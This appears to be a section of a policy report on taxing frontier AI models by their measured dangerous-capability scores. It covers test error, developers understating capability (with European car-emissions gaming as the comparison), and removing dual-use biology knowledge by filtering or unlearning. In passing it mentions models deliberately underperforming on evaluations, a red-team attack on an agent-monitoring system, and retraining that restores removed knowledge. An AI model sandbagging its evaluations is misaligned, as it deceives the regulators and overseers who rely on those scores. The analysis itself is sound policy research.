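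An assessor also can't count on a test staying hard for long. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier in June 2026, and OpenAI reported 98 percent for Astra at its launch in September. The assessor would need harder tasks ready before models solved the old ones, which means writing tasks that no current model can do. Such tasks are difficult to check for mistakes because there are no successful attempts to compare.

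### Designations made as a precaution

A tax law could charge the higher amount whenever the tests can't rule out a score above 60, which would be as cautious as OpenAI was with GPT-5.3-Codex. It could instead charge that amount only when the tests show that the score is above 60, or whenever the best estimate is above 60. The table gives the expected tiered bill under each rule, using 95 percent confidence for the first two. The standard error is 4 points with 150 tasks and 2 points with 600.

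| When the upper tier applies | True score 57, 150 tasks ($ million) | True score 57, 600 tasks ($ million) | True score 63, 150 tasks ($ million) | True score 63, 600 tasks ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate is above 60 | 95 | 63 | 205 | 237 |
| Tests can't rule out a score above 60 | 213 | 162 | 248 | 250 |
| Tests show a score above 60 | 52 | 50 | 87 | 138 |
| Correct bill | 50 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

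With 150 tasks, the precautionary rule charges the developer of the less dangerous model more than four times what it should owe, while the rule that requires proof charges the developer of the more dangerous model about a third of what it should owe. The rules also give developers opposite incentives for testing. Under the precautionary rule, a developer whose model has a true score of 57 would save $51 million on average by paying for 450 more tasks. If the state had to prove the score, a developer whose model has a true score of 63 would save the same amount by keeping the test small.

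Kaplow argues that the amount of evidence required for a penalty should depend on how the requirement affects behaviour. A weaker requirement deters a larger number of harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones, and the best requirement balances the two. It may differ from a rule that harm must be more likely than not. If failing to charge a dangerous model could be catastrophic, weaker evidence should be enough. A levy that rises smoothly with the score mostly avoids this choice because it doesn't require deciding whether a model is above or below a threshold.

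The law would also have to specify which evidence can rule a danger out. METR's time-horizon test couldn't exclude a horizon above 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still concluded from other test results OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in capabilities, that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That is sensible expert judgement, but it would be hard to turn into a formula for a tax bill.

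Taxing precautionary designations would also discourage companies from making them. If OpenAI had owed $200 million in tax for designating GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability, the company would have had a reason to wait for proof and to delay the protections that come with the designation. A separate assessment for tax would avoid this but would require testing the model twice.

### Reducing the error and what it costs

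The simplest remedy is to remove the notches. The earlier schedule, which charges $2.5 million per point from 40 to 60 and $10 million per point above 60, keeps the tiers without the jump. A model with a true score of 57 owes $42.5 million under it, and a 4-point error raises the expected bill only to about $46 million. The disadvantage is that every point affects the bill, so a developer always has something to gain from disputing its score, whereas under the tiered levy a developer whose model scores 50 has almost nothing to gain.

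Using more tasks works under any schedule but can be expensive. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, so even ten runs would cost far less than putting a model in the wrong tier. Writing and checking tasks takes much more labour than running them. Creating SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 problems, and many faults still got through. At a hypothetical $1,000 a review, that would cost about $5 million. This is small compared with a $200 million jump in the bill, but specialists in dangerous viruses are much scarcer than software engineers.

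AI models can do some of the checking. Among the tasks flagged in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, AI agents and a researcher identified 200 as broken, while teams of five engineers identified 249. OpenAI calls the agents' labels conservative. An assessor could use agents for frequent checks and keep human reviewers for tasks that affect large amounts of tax, though this approach would miss some faults.

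Retests reduce random error only if the assessor averages the results. Averaging two independent tests of a model with a true score of 57 cuts the standard error from 4 points to 2.8 and the expected tiered bill from $95 million to $79 million. If the developer may instead ask for a second test and keep the lower score, the levy becomes biased. The developer of a model with a true score of 63 would then pay $170 million on average instead of the $250 million it owes.

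Developers would also ask for too many retests. Kaplow explains that a taxpayer who corrects an error gains the reduction in tax but ignores the treasury's equal loss, so it will spend more on the correction than society gains. The problem is relatively worst for small errors, and he suggests allowing appeals only against large ones. Under the linear schedule, a developer would spend up to $10 million to remove one point from its score, even if the point was due to chance and had no effect on how it built the model.

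Averaging scores over several years would smooth the bills further but delay their response to real changes. If better elicitation raised a model's score from 50 to 55 to 60 over three years, the average in the third year would be 55, and the linear schedule would collect $50 million too little.

To correct systematic error, the assessor should regularly recalibrate the test by auditing the tasks, updating the harness and checking the scores against other evidence of danger. Each correction could change every bill at once. If a corrected test added ten points to all scores, each developer whose model already scored above 40 would owe another $100 million a year, even though the model hadn't changed. That increase would be right if faulty tasks had led the old test to understate the models' ability. If the new tasks were just easier, the assessor should raise the thresholds by ten points to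 keep the bills the same.

The law would have to decide whether such corrections apply to past years. Kaplow and Shavell's argument suggests they usually shouldn't, because a developer can't go back and train a model differently in response to an error nobody foresaw. The exception is an error the developer knew about or caused, for instance by training on leaked tasks. Collecting the missing tax in those cases would give developers a reason to report faults that work in their favour.

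## Developers' incentive to understate capability

Developers now have good reasons to look hard for danger in their own models. They need to know which safeguards to build, and they want to find weaknesses before attackers do. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise uncovered several previously unknown flaws. Under a levy with credits for safeguards, those findings could have reduced Anthropic's credit.

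Suppose thorough tests cost $3 million and have a 30 percent chance of showing that a model's hazard score is 62 instead of 58. If learning this early is worth $20 million to the developer, because it can fix its safeguards in time, the expected benefit is $6 million, and without the tax the tests are worth running. But the discovery would also add $40 million to the tax bill under the linear schedule and $200 million under the tiered schedule, so under either one the developer is better off not testing.

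### Ways to get a lower score

If a levy relied on developers' own tests, developers could understate a model's abilities in several ways, most of which don't require lying. The simplest is weak elicitation, since testers can always say that the budget for tools and attempts ran out. The EU's code of practice tries to prevent this by requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of likely attackers, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But the leading developers largely set the state of the art themselves, so if a tax led all of them to put in less effort, the standard would fall too.

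Selective reporting is nearly as easy. If a developer runs five versions of a test, each with a standard error of 4 points, the lowest result will on average be nearly 5 points below the true score. By reporting only that result, the developer saves about $47 million under the linear schedule without falsifying any result.

A developer could also time upgrades to fall between assessments. It could test a model in January, add tools worth eight points in February, and owe nothing for them until the next assessment. It could also submit a less capable version, such as one from before the last round of training. Under the EU code, outside evaluators should get access to versions with the fewest safety measures, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). That helps keep refusals and filters from hiding what a model can do, but an assessor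 would still have to confirm that the version was fully trained. A developer might also tune a model to do badly on the official tasks while keeping the same skills on other tasks. The model might also underperform deliberately, whether or not its developer wanted it to.

Some scoring rules make understatement easier. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows that companies can game certain rules by randomising, such as a rule based on a system's accuracy for the group of users it serves worst. A levy on a model's highest score has the same weakness. Suppose a developer has one version that scores 80 in biology and 30 in cybersecurity, and another with those scores reversed. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, the product will score about 55 in both fields. The developer will then owe $50 million under the tiered schedule, although either version alone would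 incur $250 million. An attacker can still get an answer from the version that is stronger in the relevant field by repeating the request. Testing and taxing each set of weights separately would prevent this.

### What it takes to deter understatement

A developer that cares only about expected cost will report honestly if

total payment on detection ≥ tax avoided ÷ chance of detection.

A developer that lowers its model's score from 62 to 58 avoids $200 million in tax under the tiered schedule and $40 million under the linear one. The table shows how much the developer must pay if the assessor detects the understatement.

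| Chance of detection | Payment needed, tiered levy ($ million) | Payment needed, linear levy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 800 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 400 | 80 |
| 80% | 250 | 50 |

These totals include the tax the developer avoided. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty on top of that tax is $800 million under the tiered schedule or $160 million under the linear one, four times the amount avoided in both cases.

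Penalties of this size may not work. A start-up with $300 million in assets can't pay $1 billion, so raising the fine above $300 million would not deter it any further. The assessor also has to prove the understatement, not just notice it. Honest measurement error can easily be four points, so a retest that gives 62 instead of 58 is poor evidence of cheating, and few courts would impose a $1 billion penalty on that basis. The true chance of detecting and proving a small understatement might be well below 20 percent.

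Under the tiered schedule, only developers near a threshold gain from hiding a few points, so the assessor could concentrate on models that score just below 40 or 60.

### Whether misreporting makes models more dangerous

Even if every developer understates its score, a levy might still have the intended effect on the models. Similarly, Harford found in *Firm behavior under imperfectly enforceable pollution standards and taxes* (1978) that a firm evading part of a pollution tax still reduces its actual waste until the cost of removing one more unit equals the tax on a reported unit. Raising all the expected penalties for evasion by the same proportion doesn't change how much the firm pollutes.

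Sandmo (2002), in *Efficient Environmental Policy with Imperfect Compliance*, sets out the reasoning, and it is easy to adapt to hazard scores. Let S be the number of points by which a model's true score exceeds 40, u the number of points the developer hides, t the tax per point, and a the chance of an inspection that reveals the truth. A developer caught hiding u points pays the full tax plus a penalty P(u). Then

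expected payment = t × S − [(1 − a) × t × u − a × P(u)].

The bracketed term is the developer's expected gain from hiding points, which depends on u but not on S. Lowering the true score by one point therefore saves the developer t, however many points it hides.

Suppose a model's true score is 70, the tax is $10 million for each point above 40, and the chance of inspection is 20 percent. A developer caught hiding u points owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of $2 million × u². The developer's best choice is to hide ten points, which reduces its expected payment from $300 million to $260 million. If it lowers the true score to 69, it will still hide ten points and expect to pay $250 million. That one-point reduction saves $10 million, the same amount it would save if the developer reported honestly. Doubling the chance of inspection would make the developer hide fewer than four points, but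 lowering the true score by a point would still save $10 million.

Sandmo shows that the result holds for firms that dislike risk, provided that the firm reports some but not all of its emissions and the penalty per hidden unit rises with the amount hidden. If the penalty is a constant $20 million a point, the developer in the example will hide all 30 points, and removing one will save it only $6 million. The chance of inspection must also be fixed or depend only on the amount hidden. Sandmo gives the example of dead fish floating ashore, which would draw inspectors to a factory with high emissions. Developers would save more than $10 million by removing a point if accidents similarly drew inspectors to dangerous models, and less if unusually low reports drew inspectors instead.

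Harford's result carries over only partly to a capability levy. It doesn't hold for a schedule with notches. In an earlier example, a developer spent $160 million to lower a model's score from 68 to 60 and avoid the upper tier. If it could hide four points at no risk, it would stop at 64 and spend only $80 million. Evasion also makes it cheaper to release a dangerous model. If a model with a true score of 70 earned $280 million, its developer wouldn't release it if it had to pay $300 million, but would if evasion reduced the expected payment to $260 million.

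The biggest difference from a pollution tax is that hiding a model's capability can directly increase the harm it does, because the reported score may also determine which safeguards the model gets and who may use it. A tonne of smoke does the same damage whether or not the factory's owner reports it. A developer that stops looking for dangerous abilities also won't know what to protect against, whereas Harford's firm knows how much it pollutes.

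### What happened to European car ratings

European cars provide the closest evidence of what happens to a test when taxes start to depend on it. Laboratories measured the cars' fuel consumption on a treadmill, and for about a decade the results were used for labels and advertising but not for any limit or tax on carbon emissions. The EU announced a limit on carmakers' average carbon dioxide emissions in 2007, and France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands tied car taxes to emission ratings between 2008 and 2010. No carmaker met the EU limit when it was announced. If they had changed nothing, the average fine would have been €1,250 a car.

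Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, compared the ratings with the fuel drivers actually used. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company whose customers enter their odometer reading whenever they refuel. Dividing the litres bought by the distance driven since the previous refuelling gives a car's real consumption. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million refuellings by 266,000 drivers.

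Cars from 1998, the start of the sample, used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than their ratings indicated. For 2014 models, the gap was almost 55 percent. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in ratings since the policies began was false. The gap still grew by about 34 percentage points after they allowed for the car's model and age, how far people drove it and when. All carmakers faced the new rules at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. They call their evidence suggestive, but they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT 2017) reports a similar rise, from 9 to 42 percent, in data on about 1.1 million vehicles from several countries.

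Much of this required no fraud. The carmakers paid the laboratories, and the rules didn't expressly forbid submitting modified cars. Carmakers removed side mirrors, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. The same test had been a fairly stable guide to fuel use when its main purpose was to inform buyers. Developers' current openness about dangerous capabilities is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if the results determined their tax.

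Reynaert (2020) found that carmakers lowered their emissions ratings by 14 percent through a mixture of better technology and gaming, and that the EU missed its emissions target. The gap between rated and actual emissions grew at every major carmaker, and the differences between types of car did not widen much. A regulator who knew this could therefore have tightened the limit to compensate. This would probably be harder with AI, because there are few frontier developers and they might understate their results by very different amounts.

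Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers could gain from the gaming, even if it fooled them completely. They simulated a rule that required each carmaker to cut its average rating by 5 percent. When carmakers complied honestly by changing prices to sell a different mix of cars, the median price rose by €1,860. Gaming the test avoided most of this and left buyers about €215 per household better off, after subtracting €17 for choosing the wrong car because of false ratings. These figures leave out the damage to the climate. If carmakers could save fuel cheaply, or faced no limit at all, gaming made buyers worse off.

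If a developer understated how dangerous its model was, its customers might get a cheaper or more capable model. They would have little reason to complain, since most of the added risk would fall on other people.

Competition makes the problem worse. In the simulations, a carmaker that gamed the test alone increased its profits by 20 percent without an emissions rule and by 38 percent with one. Under the rule, an honest carmaker lost 16 percent of its profits when all the others gamed the test. An AI developer that tested its models thoroughly could face similar pressure if its rivals didn't.

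Volkswagen went further and programmed its cars to cheat on the official emissions test. Its settlements with the EPA, the American environmental regulator, covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. The company fooled the regulator for seven years, and its cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxide, according to the lawsuit that Raby (2018) describes. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by driving the cars on real roads with portable measuring equipment. *The Volkswagen Air Pollution Emissions Litigation* recounts that the ICCT funded the study with a grant of only $69,000. The ICCT hoped to persuade Europe to adopt the American technology and wasn't looking for fraud.

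Researchers could discover that Volkswagen had understated its cars' emissions because anyone can buy a car and put a sensor on its exhaust. An outsider who pays for access to a closed AI model can test only the version behind its safeguards. A developer that misreported what the model could do without those safeguards might therefore avoid discovery for longer than Volkswagen did.

### Reasons to report a high score

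A low fuel rating reduced carmakers' taxes and also attracted customers. For AI developers, these two goals conflict, because many customers want capable models. OpenAI publicised the settings that had raised its model's score on ARC-AGI-3. High scores also help a developer raise money, recruit researchers and win government contracts. Under the linear schedule, a developer that earns an extra $12 million a year for each point has no reason to understate its score.

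The need to attract customers probably discourages understatement most in cybersecurity, where companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their software and a defence ministry may want one that can attack an enemy's. It is a much weaker deterrent in biology, since hardly any legitimate customer wants help with weapons. A developer could also advertise high scores on tests of general ability while reporting low ones on tests of danger.

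However, a developer that told investors its model was the best at hacking could not easily tell the assessor that it was mediocre. The assessor could compare tax reports with advertisements, investor presentations and bids for government work, and investigate the largest discrepancies. Developers might respond by making vaguer claims in public and demonstrating their models in private.

### Checking developers' results

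The most direct remedy is for the assessor to run the tests. Outside testers aren't necessarily stricter. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may design evaluations that look rigorous but are easy to pass, and may prefer to hire outsiders whose tests are easier. In Europe, carmakers paid the outside laboratories that tested their cars. If developers had to fund the tests, they could pay a fee to the state, which would choose and pay the testers.

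An assessor also needs to know what the developer's own staff have found. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The company would give them any information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to state. An assessor with that access could see all five results instead of only the lowest. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators, but the findings had no effect on their companies' taxes when they did so. Access can also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the model involved.

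Surprise retests would make it harder for developers to time tests to their advantage or submit weaker versions of their models. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option for embedded assessments. The assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and check on a later visit that the company was using the same ones. A developer that didn't know the date couldn't prepare a special version for the test, although it could still underinvest in elicitation all year.

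Reassessing models later would deal with weak elicitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that researchers often discover unexpected capabilities after release. If a model scored 58 at first and 62 three years later, the back-tax would be $120 million under the linear schedule or $600 million under the tiered one, plus interest. As with corrections to a faulty test, a developer that had tested properly should not owe back-tax. To check whether a developer had done so, the law could require every developer to keep a copy of each model it submits. The assessor would then rerun the old model with tools available at the time of the first test. If it scored 62, the developer would owe back-tax. If it reached 62 only with newer tools, the higher tax would apply from the date of the new test.

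Reassessment would also allow lower penalties. If it raised the chance of detection from 20 to 80 percent, the payment needed to deter a four-point understatement would fall from $200 million to $50 million under the linear schedule. Reassessment would work less well for a company that might close before the second test, so the state might ask a start-up for a deposit.

Rewards for whistleblowers could expose selective reporting, because employees know which results their company left out. A 15 percent share of a $200 million recovery would be $30 million, which might be enough to make up for a lost career. But employees can't disclose results from tests their company never ran.

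A developer might also refuse to let the assessor examine its model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and access to models under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A levy could add a financial penalty by placing any model the assessor can't examine in the highest tier. Under the tiered schedule, this penalty would have no effect on the most dangerous models, because a developer whose model scores 80 already owes the top-tier charge of $250 million. Under the linear schedule, the assessor could assume a score of 100 and charge $600 million, which is $200 million more than the same developer would owe after an honest test. The rule would also have to cover missing records and long delays, or developers would use those instead of refusing. Small companies with harmless models would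 need a cheap way to prove that the models are harmless.

### Whether society would know less

A tax on measured capability could leave society knowing less about dangerous models than it does now. Developers publish a good deal of unfavourable information, such as Anthropic's results on Mythos 5.1 and Firefox. If publishing such a result raised a developer's tax, the developer would have a reason to publish less or to stop running the test. Outside researchers and rival developers would then lose information that helps them prepare defences.

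Giving the assessor deeper access wouldn't fully remove the incentive to understate capability. If officials can use everything a developer's staff discover, the developer pays less tax when its staff discover less. The law could require certain tests, but a developer can complete them all without looking for other dangerous capabilities.

The state could reduce the problem by basing the bill only on the assessor's own tests and barring the tax office, for a year, say, from using findings that the developer promptly reports to a safety regulator. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would again have a reason to spend $3 million on tests with an expected benefit of $6 million. If the assessor's tests missed the four extra points, the state would lose as much as $40 million in tax under the linear schedule. That revenue may be worth losing to learn about the danger sooner.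 The protection should not cover results that a developer hid and reported only once an inspection was likely.

A levy could also increase what society knows. Most outside evaluators have so far tested models through external interfaces, according to Charnock and colleagues, and a tax authority with legal powers and a budget could demand much more access. If the levy relied on developers' own results, society would probably lose more information than it gained. With well-funded independent tests, society could learn more about the dangers those tests cover but might still learn less about new ones, because a developer's own researchers usually have the first chance to notice them.

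## Dual-use capabilities and the incentive to remove them

A developer can also lower its model's score honestly, by removing a dangerous capability. But many dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill has both harmful and beneficial uses, so removing them can also make the model less useful for beneficial work.

### What a levy does to vaccines and software security

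A scientist designing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters cells, which mutations help it evade the immune system and how to grow it in the laboratory. Somebody trying to make a virus more dangerous needs much of the same knowledge. The overlap is even greater in cybersecurity, where a model that looks for flaws in a web browser does the same work whether its user plans to fix or exploit them.

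A levy would probably affect cybersecurity and virology differently. Companies pay well for help securing their software, so a developer might keep its model's cybersecurity skills and raise the price. Banks would keep using the model, but the volunteers who maintain free software that banks rely on might not be able to afford it. Virology has fewer paying customers, and much of the benefit goes to people who never buy anything from the developer, such as everyone a new vaccine protects. A developer might remove virology knowledge from its model to save a modest amount of tax, even if that knowledge was worth far more to everyone else.

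The economic rule is to tax harm to others and give a credit for benefits to others that the developer can't sell. Benefits that customers pay for need no credit, because the revenue already gives the developer a reason to keep the capability. Faivre and Cen note that Pigou recognised unpaid benefits and gave the example of knowledge spreading beyond those who produced it.

Suppose virology knowledge raises a model's hazard score from 60 to 70. The knowledge causes $100 million a year in expected harm and adds the same amount to the developer's tax bill under a linear rate. Customers pay $30 million a year for it, and patients and researchers who pay the developer nothing get another $120 million in benefits. Society gains $50 million a year from keeping the knowledge (30 + 120 − 100), but the developer would lose $70 million and so removes it. A $120 million credit for the unpaid benefit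 would leave the developer $50 million ahead, so it would keep the knowledge. If the unpaid benefit and the credit were only $40 million, keeping the knowledge would leave both society and the developer $30 million worse off, and the developer would rightly remove it.

Without a levy, the developer would keep the knowledge in both cases, including the one where it should be removed. A tax on harm alone corrects that mistake but also leads the developer to remove knowledge worth keeping. The credit avoids both mistakes, but only if officials can estimate a benefit that has no market price.

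### Sugar is easier to remove

Britain's levy on soft drinks led many manufacturers to change their products. It charges by the litre, in tiers based on sugar content. The government announced it well in advance, and many manufacturers brought their drinks below a threshold before it took effect. Anyone can measure the sugar in a bottle from a shop, so manufacturers had less room to game the test than European carmakers did.

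A manufacturer can replace sugar with a sweetener and leave the rest of the recipe alone, but a model's knowledge of pathogens is hard to separate from its knowledge of vaccines. Changing a recipe is also quicker than training a new model, and the most durable ways of removing a capability have to be applied during training. If a levy took effect at short notice, developers would probably turn to weaker methods that work on finished models.

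### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to leave it out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Their strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 typical of papers on hazardous biology. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main training run. A looser version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to let harmless documents back in. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed.

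The hazard questions in the table come from WMDP-Bio, which tests fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. Guessing would score about 25 percent. The harder format never presents the possible answers together.

| Training text | Hazard questions, multiple choice (%) | Hazard questions, harder format (%) | General exam, MMLU (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
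|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Looser filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Both filters barely changed the model's general ability, but they lowered its accuracy to about chance in the harder format. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they removed 40% to 50% of its advantage over guessing.

However, these general tests are too broad to show whether the model would still be useful in a vaccine laboratory. The blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". When O'Brien and colleagues checked it on a mix of scientific papers and web pages, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about hazardous biology. A companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, concludes from the small overall losses that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That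 may be true for most users, but virologists are among the people most likely to need the documents the filter removed by mistake.

Anthropic's filtering had a more modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code, but more aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

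Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second classifier, which had done best at identifying harmful documents in a preliminary test. Models trained on data filtered by both classifiers scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. A developer therefore can't tell from a classifier's accuracy how much tax the filtering will save, and may have to train a model to find out.

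Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, lacked the compute to study real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. On medical text, the best filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. A tax on training compute would not reward a developer for this filtering, because the filtered model takes as much compute to train.

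These filters can separate subjects, such as medicine and biology, but not purposes, because a vaccine designer and an attacker can use the same facts about how a virus spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is a problem for a levy, which should discourage the narrowest set of abilities that causes the harm.

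### Unlearning and removable parts

Unlearning is cheaper than filtering because it works on a finished model. The developer trains the model a little further to disrupt its handling of dangerous subjects while trying to preserve everything else. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this often damages the model's ability to do legitimate science, because dangerous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changes to the parameters behind one affect the other.

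*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) measured the losses in a 14-billion-parameter model that initially scored 79.2 percent on the WMDP-Bio hazard questions and 79.7 percent on the MMLU general exam. RMU, a standard unlearning method, lowered the scores to 22.9 and 72.7 percent. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions lowered them to 1.9 and 47.9 percent, though the 1.9 percent is far below chance and so mostly reflects refusals. The paper's own method did better than either, with 17.9 percent on WMDP-Bio and 74.2 percent on MMLU.

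Unlearned knowledge can also come back by accident. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when users compress a model to four bits per parameter, which they often do to run it on cheaper hardware. An assessor who tested only the uncompressed version could cut a developer's tax for removing knowledge that compression would soon restore.

A third method confines the knowledge to parts of the model that the developer can later switch off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved some parameters in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For some other articles, they switched those parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Setting the reserved parameters to zero after training then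 removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

This method handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish, even though the training process didn't force it to. The model was slightly weaker, as if it had been trained with 5 or 6 percent less compute. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They report that they could disable a chosen capability while preserving the others.

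### Whether the knowledge stays out

Removing a capability lasts longest when it happens during training. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology and counted the steps needed to match a model that had never lost that knowledge. It took 50 steps after unlearning and 350 after either switching off the reserved parts or strict filtering. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took 13 times as much text after their strongest token filter as after unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and used the main training run to make a model worse on medical text. At 1 billion parameters, relearning then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

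The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. Another safeguard, added after training, soon failed even when the retraining used only harmless Wikipedia text.

The computing for such an attack is still cheap. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or $136 at a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour. The data would cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that collecting good retraining data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. Filtering is therefore a better defence against amateurs than against a well-funded group.

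Specialised biology models raise the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers later improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how strong those abilities would have been without the filter, so it is hard to say how much of the filter's protection the further training removed.

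These language models are all far smaller than frontier models, and it isn't clear how the results would carry over. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removes more capability from larger models, but that larger models also need less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover it.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the assessor could score the model after a fixed amount of retraining. If filtering lowered the score from 70 to 50 but retraining raised it to 65, the linear bill would be $250 million instead of $100 million. Filtering would then save the developer $50 million instead of $200 million. For closed models, retraining matters only if somebody steals the weights or the developer lets customers retrain the model.

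Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it finds elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, their filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. A test that allowed web searches might therefore show a much smaller drop in the hazard score. That may still be fair to the developer, since an attacker who can find the information with the model's help can often find it alone.

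### Sparing the good uses

The tax could exempt access by vetted users, such as vaccine laboratories and security teams. These users add little expected harm, so the lost tax revenue should be small compared with the benefit. But vetting tends to favour large institutions over independent researchers, and it can't help people who use downloaded models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant for closed models, in which the developer filters the model and gives trusted users a separate database of dual-use knowledge. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database. However, a model may use knowledge less well when it has to look it up.

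A developer could train one model with its dual-use knowledge in removable parts, then give vetted users the full version and everyone else a version without those parts. Suppose the full version scores 70 and the public one 55. If the tax were charged once for the shared weights, the developer would owe $300 million under the linear schedule, the same as if it released the full version to everyone, so the tax would give it no reason to restrict access. If the law instead charged $150 million for the public version and a tenth of the normal rate for the extra 15 points available to vetted users, the total would be $165 million. The discount would have to depend on strong protection against theft, because the full weights would still exist.

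Credits for defensive work reward benefits that an exemption misses. A developer might earn them by giving the maintainers of widely used software free access to its model, or by finding flaws that the maintainers confirm and fix. But paying per flaw would encourage developers to report thousands of trivial ones, and paying for the value of free access would encourage them to inflate the list price. Faivre and Cen similarly note that credits for compensating artists favour a few large deals if they reward the total paid, and many small payments if they reward the number of artists.

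The law could also tax a narrower set of abilities. A levy based on WMDP-Bio would tax knowledge that is useful for gene therapy, because the test includes a question about which viral vectors can deliver genes to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Testing only the steps particular to an attack would spare more research, but it would make the tests' contents more sensitive and give developers a smaller target to train against. Developers might also have to remove a whole subject to lower a narrow score if their filters can't be more selective.

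Keywords are a poor way to distinguish dangerous biology work from harmless work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on biology tasks. They often refused routine work, sometimes because a harmless request contained a suspicious word, but missed many concealed threats, such as a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. A levy that relied on similar signals would tax the wrong models.

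### Whether removal is the point

One view is that a levy succeeds if it leads developers to remove dangerous knowledge. Refusals and filters can fail, but EleutherAI argues that a model that knows nothing about the subject is unlikely to help much, even with no working safeguards. Most users would never miss detailed knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily. Losing some useful research may be reasonable when the possible harm is an epidemic.

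The opposing view is that a levy would leave defenders who follow the rules with weaker tools, while attackers could keep using older models, stolen weights or models from countries without a levy. Researchers would also lose help with the vaccines and treatments needed if an attack succeeded.

The case for removing dangerous capabilities seems stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Relatively few researchers need the most dangerous biological details, so vetted access could serve most of them. The damage from an epidemic may also be impossible to undo. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone, including people who have never used the model. Hacking skill is probably also harder to separate from ordinary programming than virology is from the rest of biology. A levy could reasonably charge close to the full rate for biological capability that is available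 outside vetted access, and give larger credits for cyber capability that developers make available to defenders first.

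## Whether the law allows a tax that depends on a regulator's assessment

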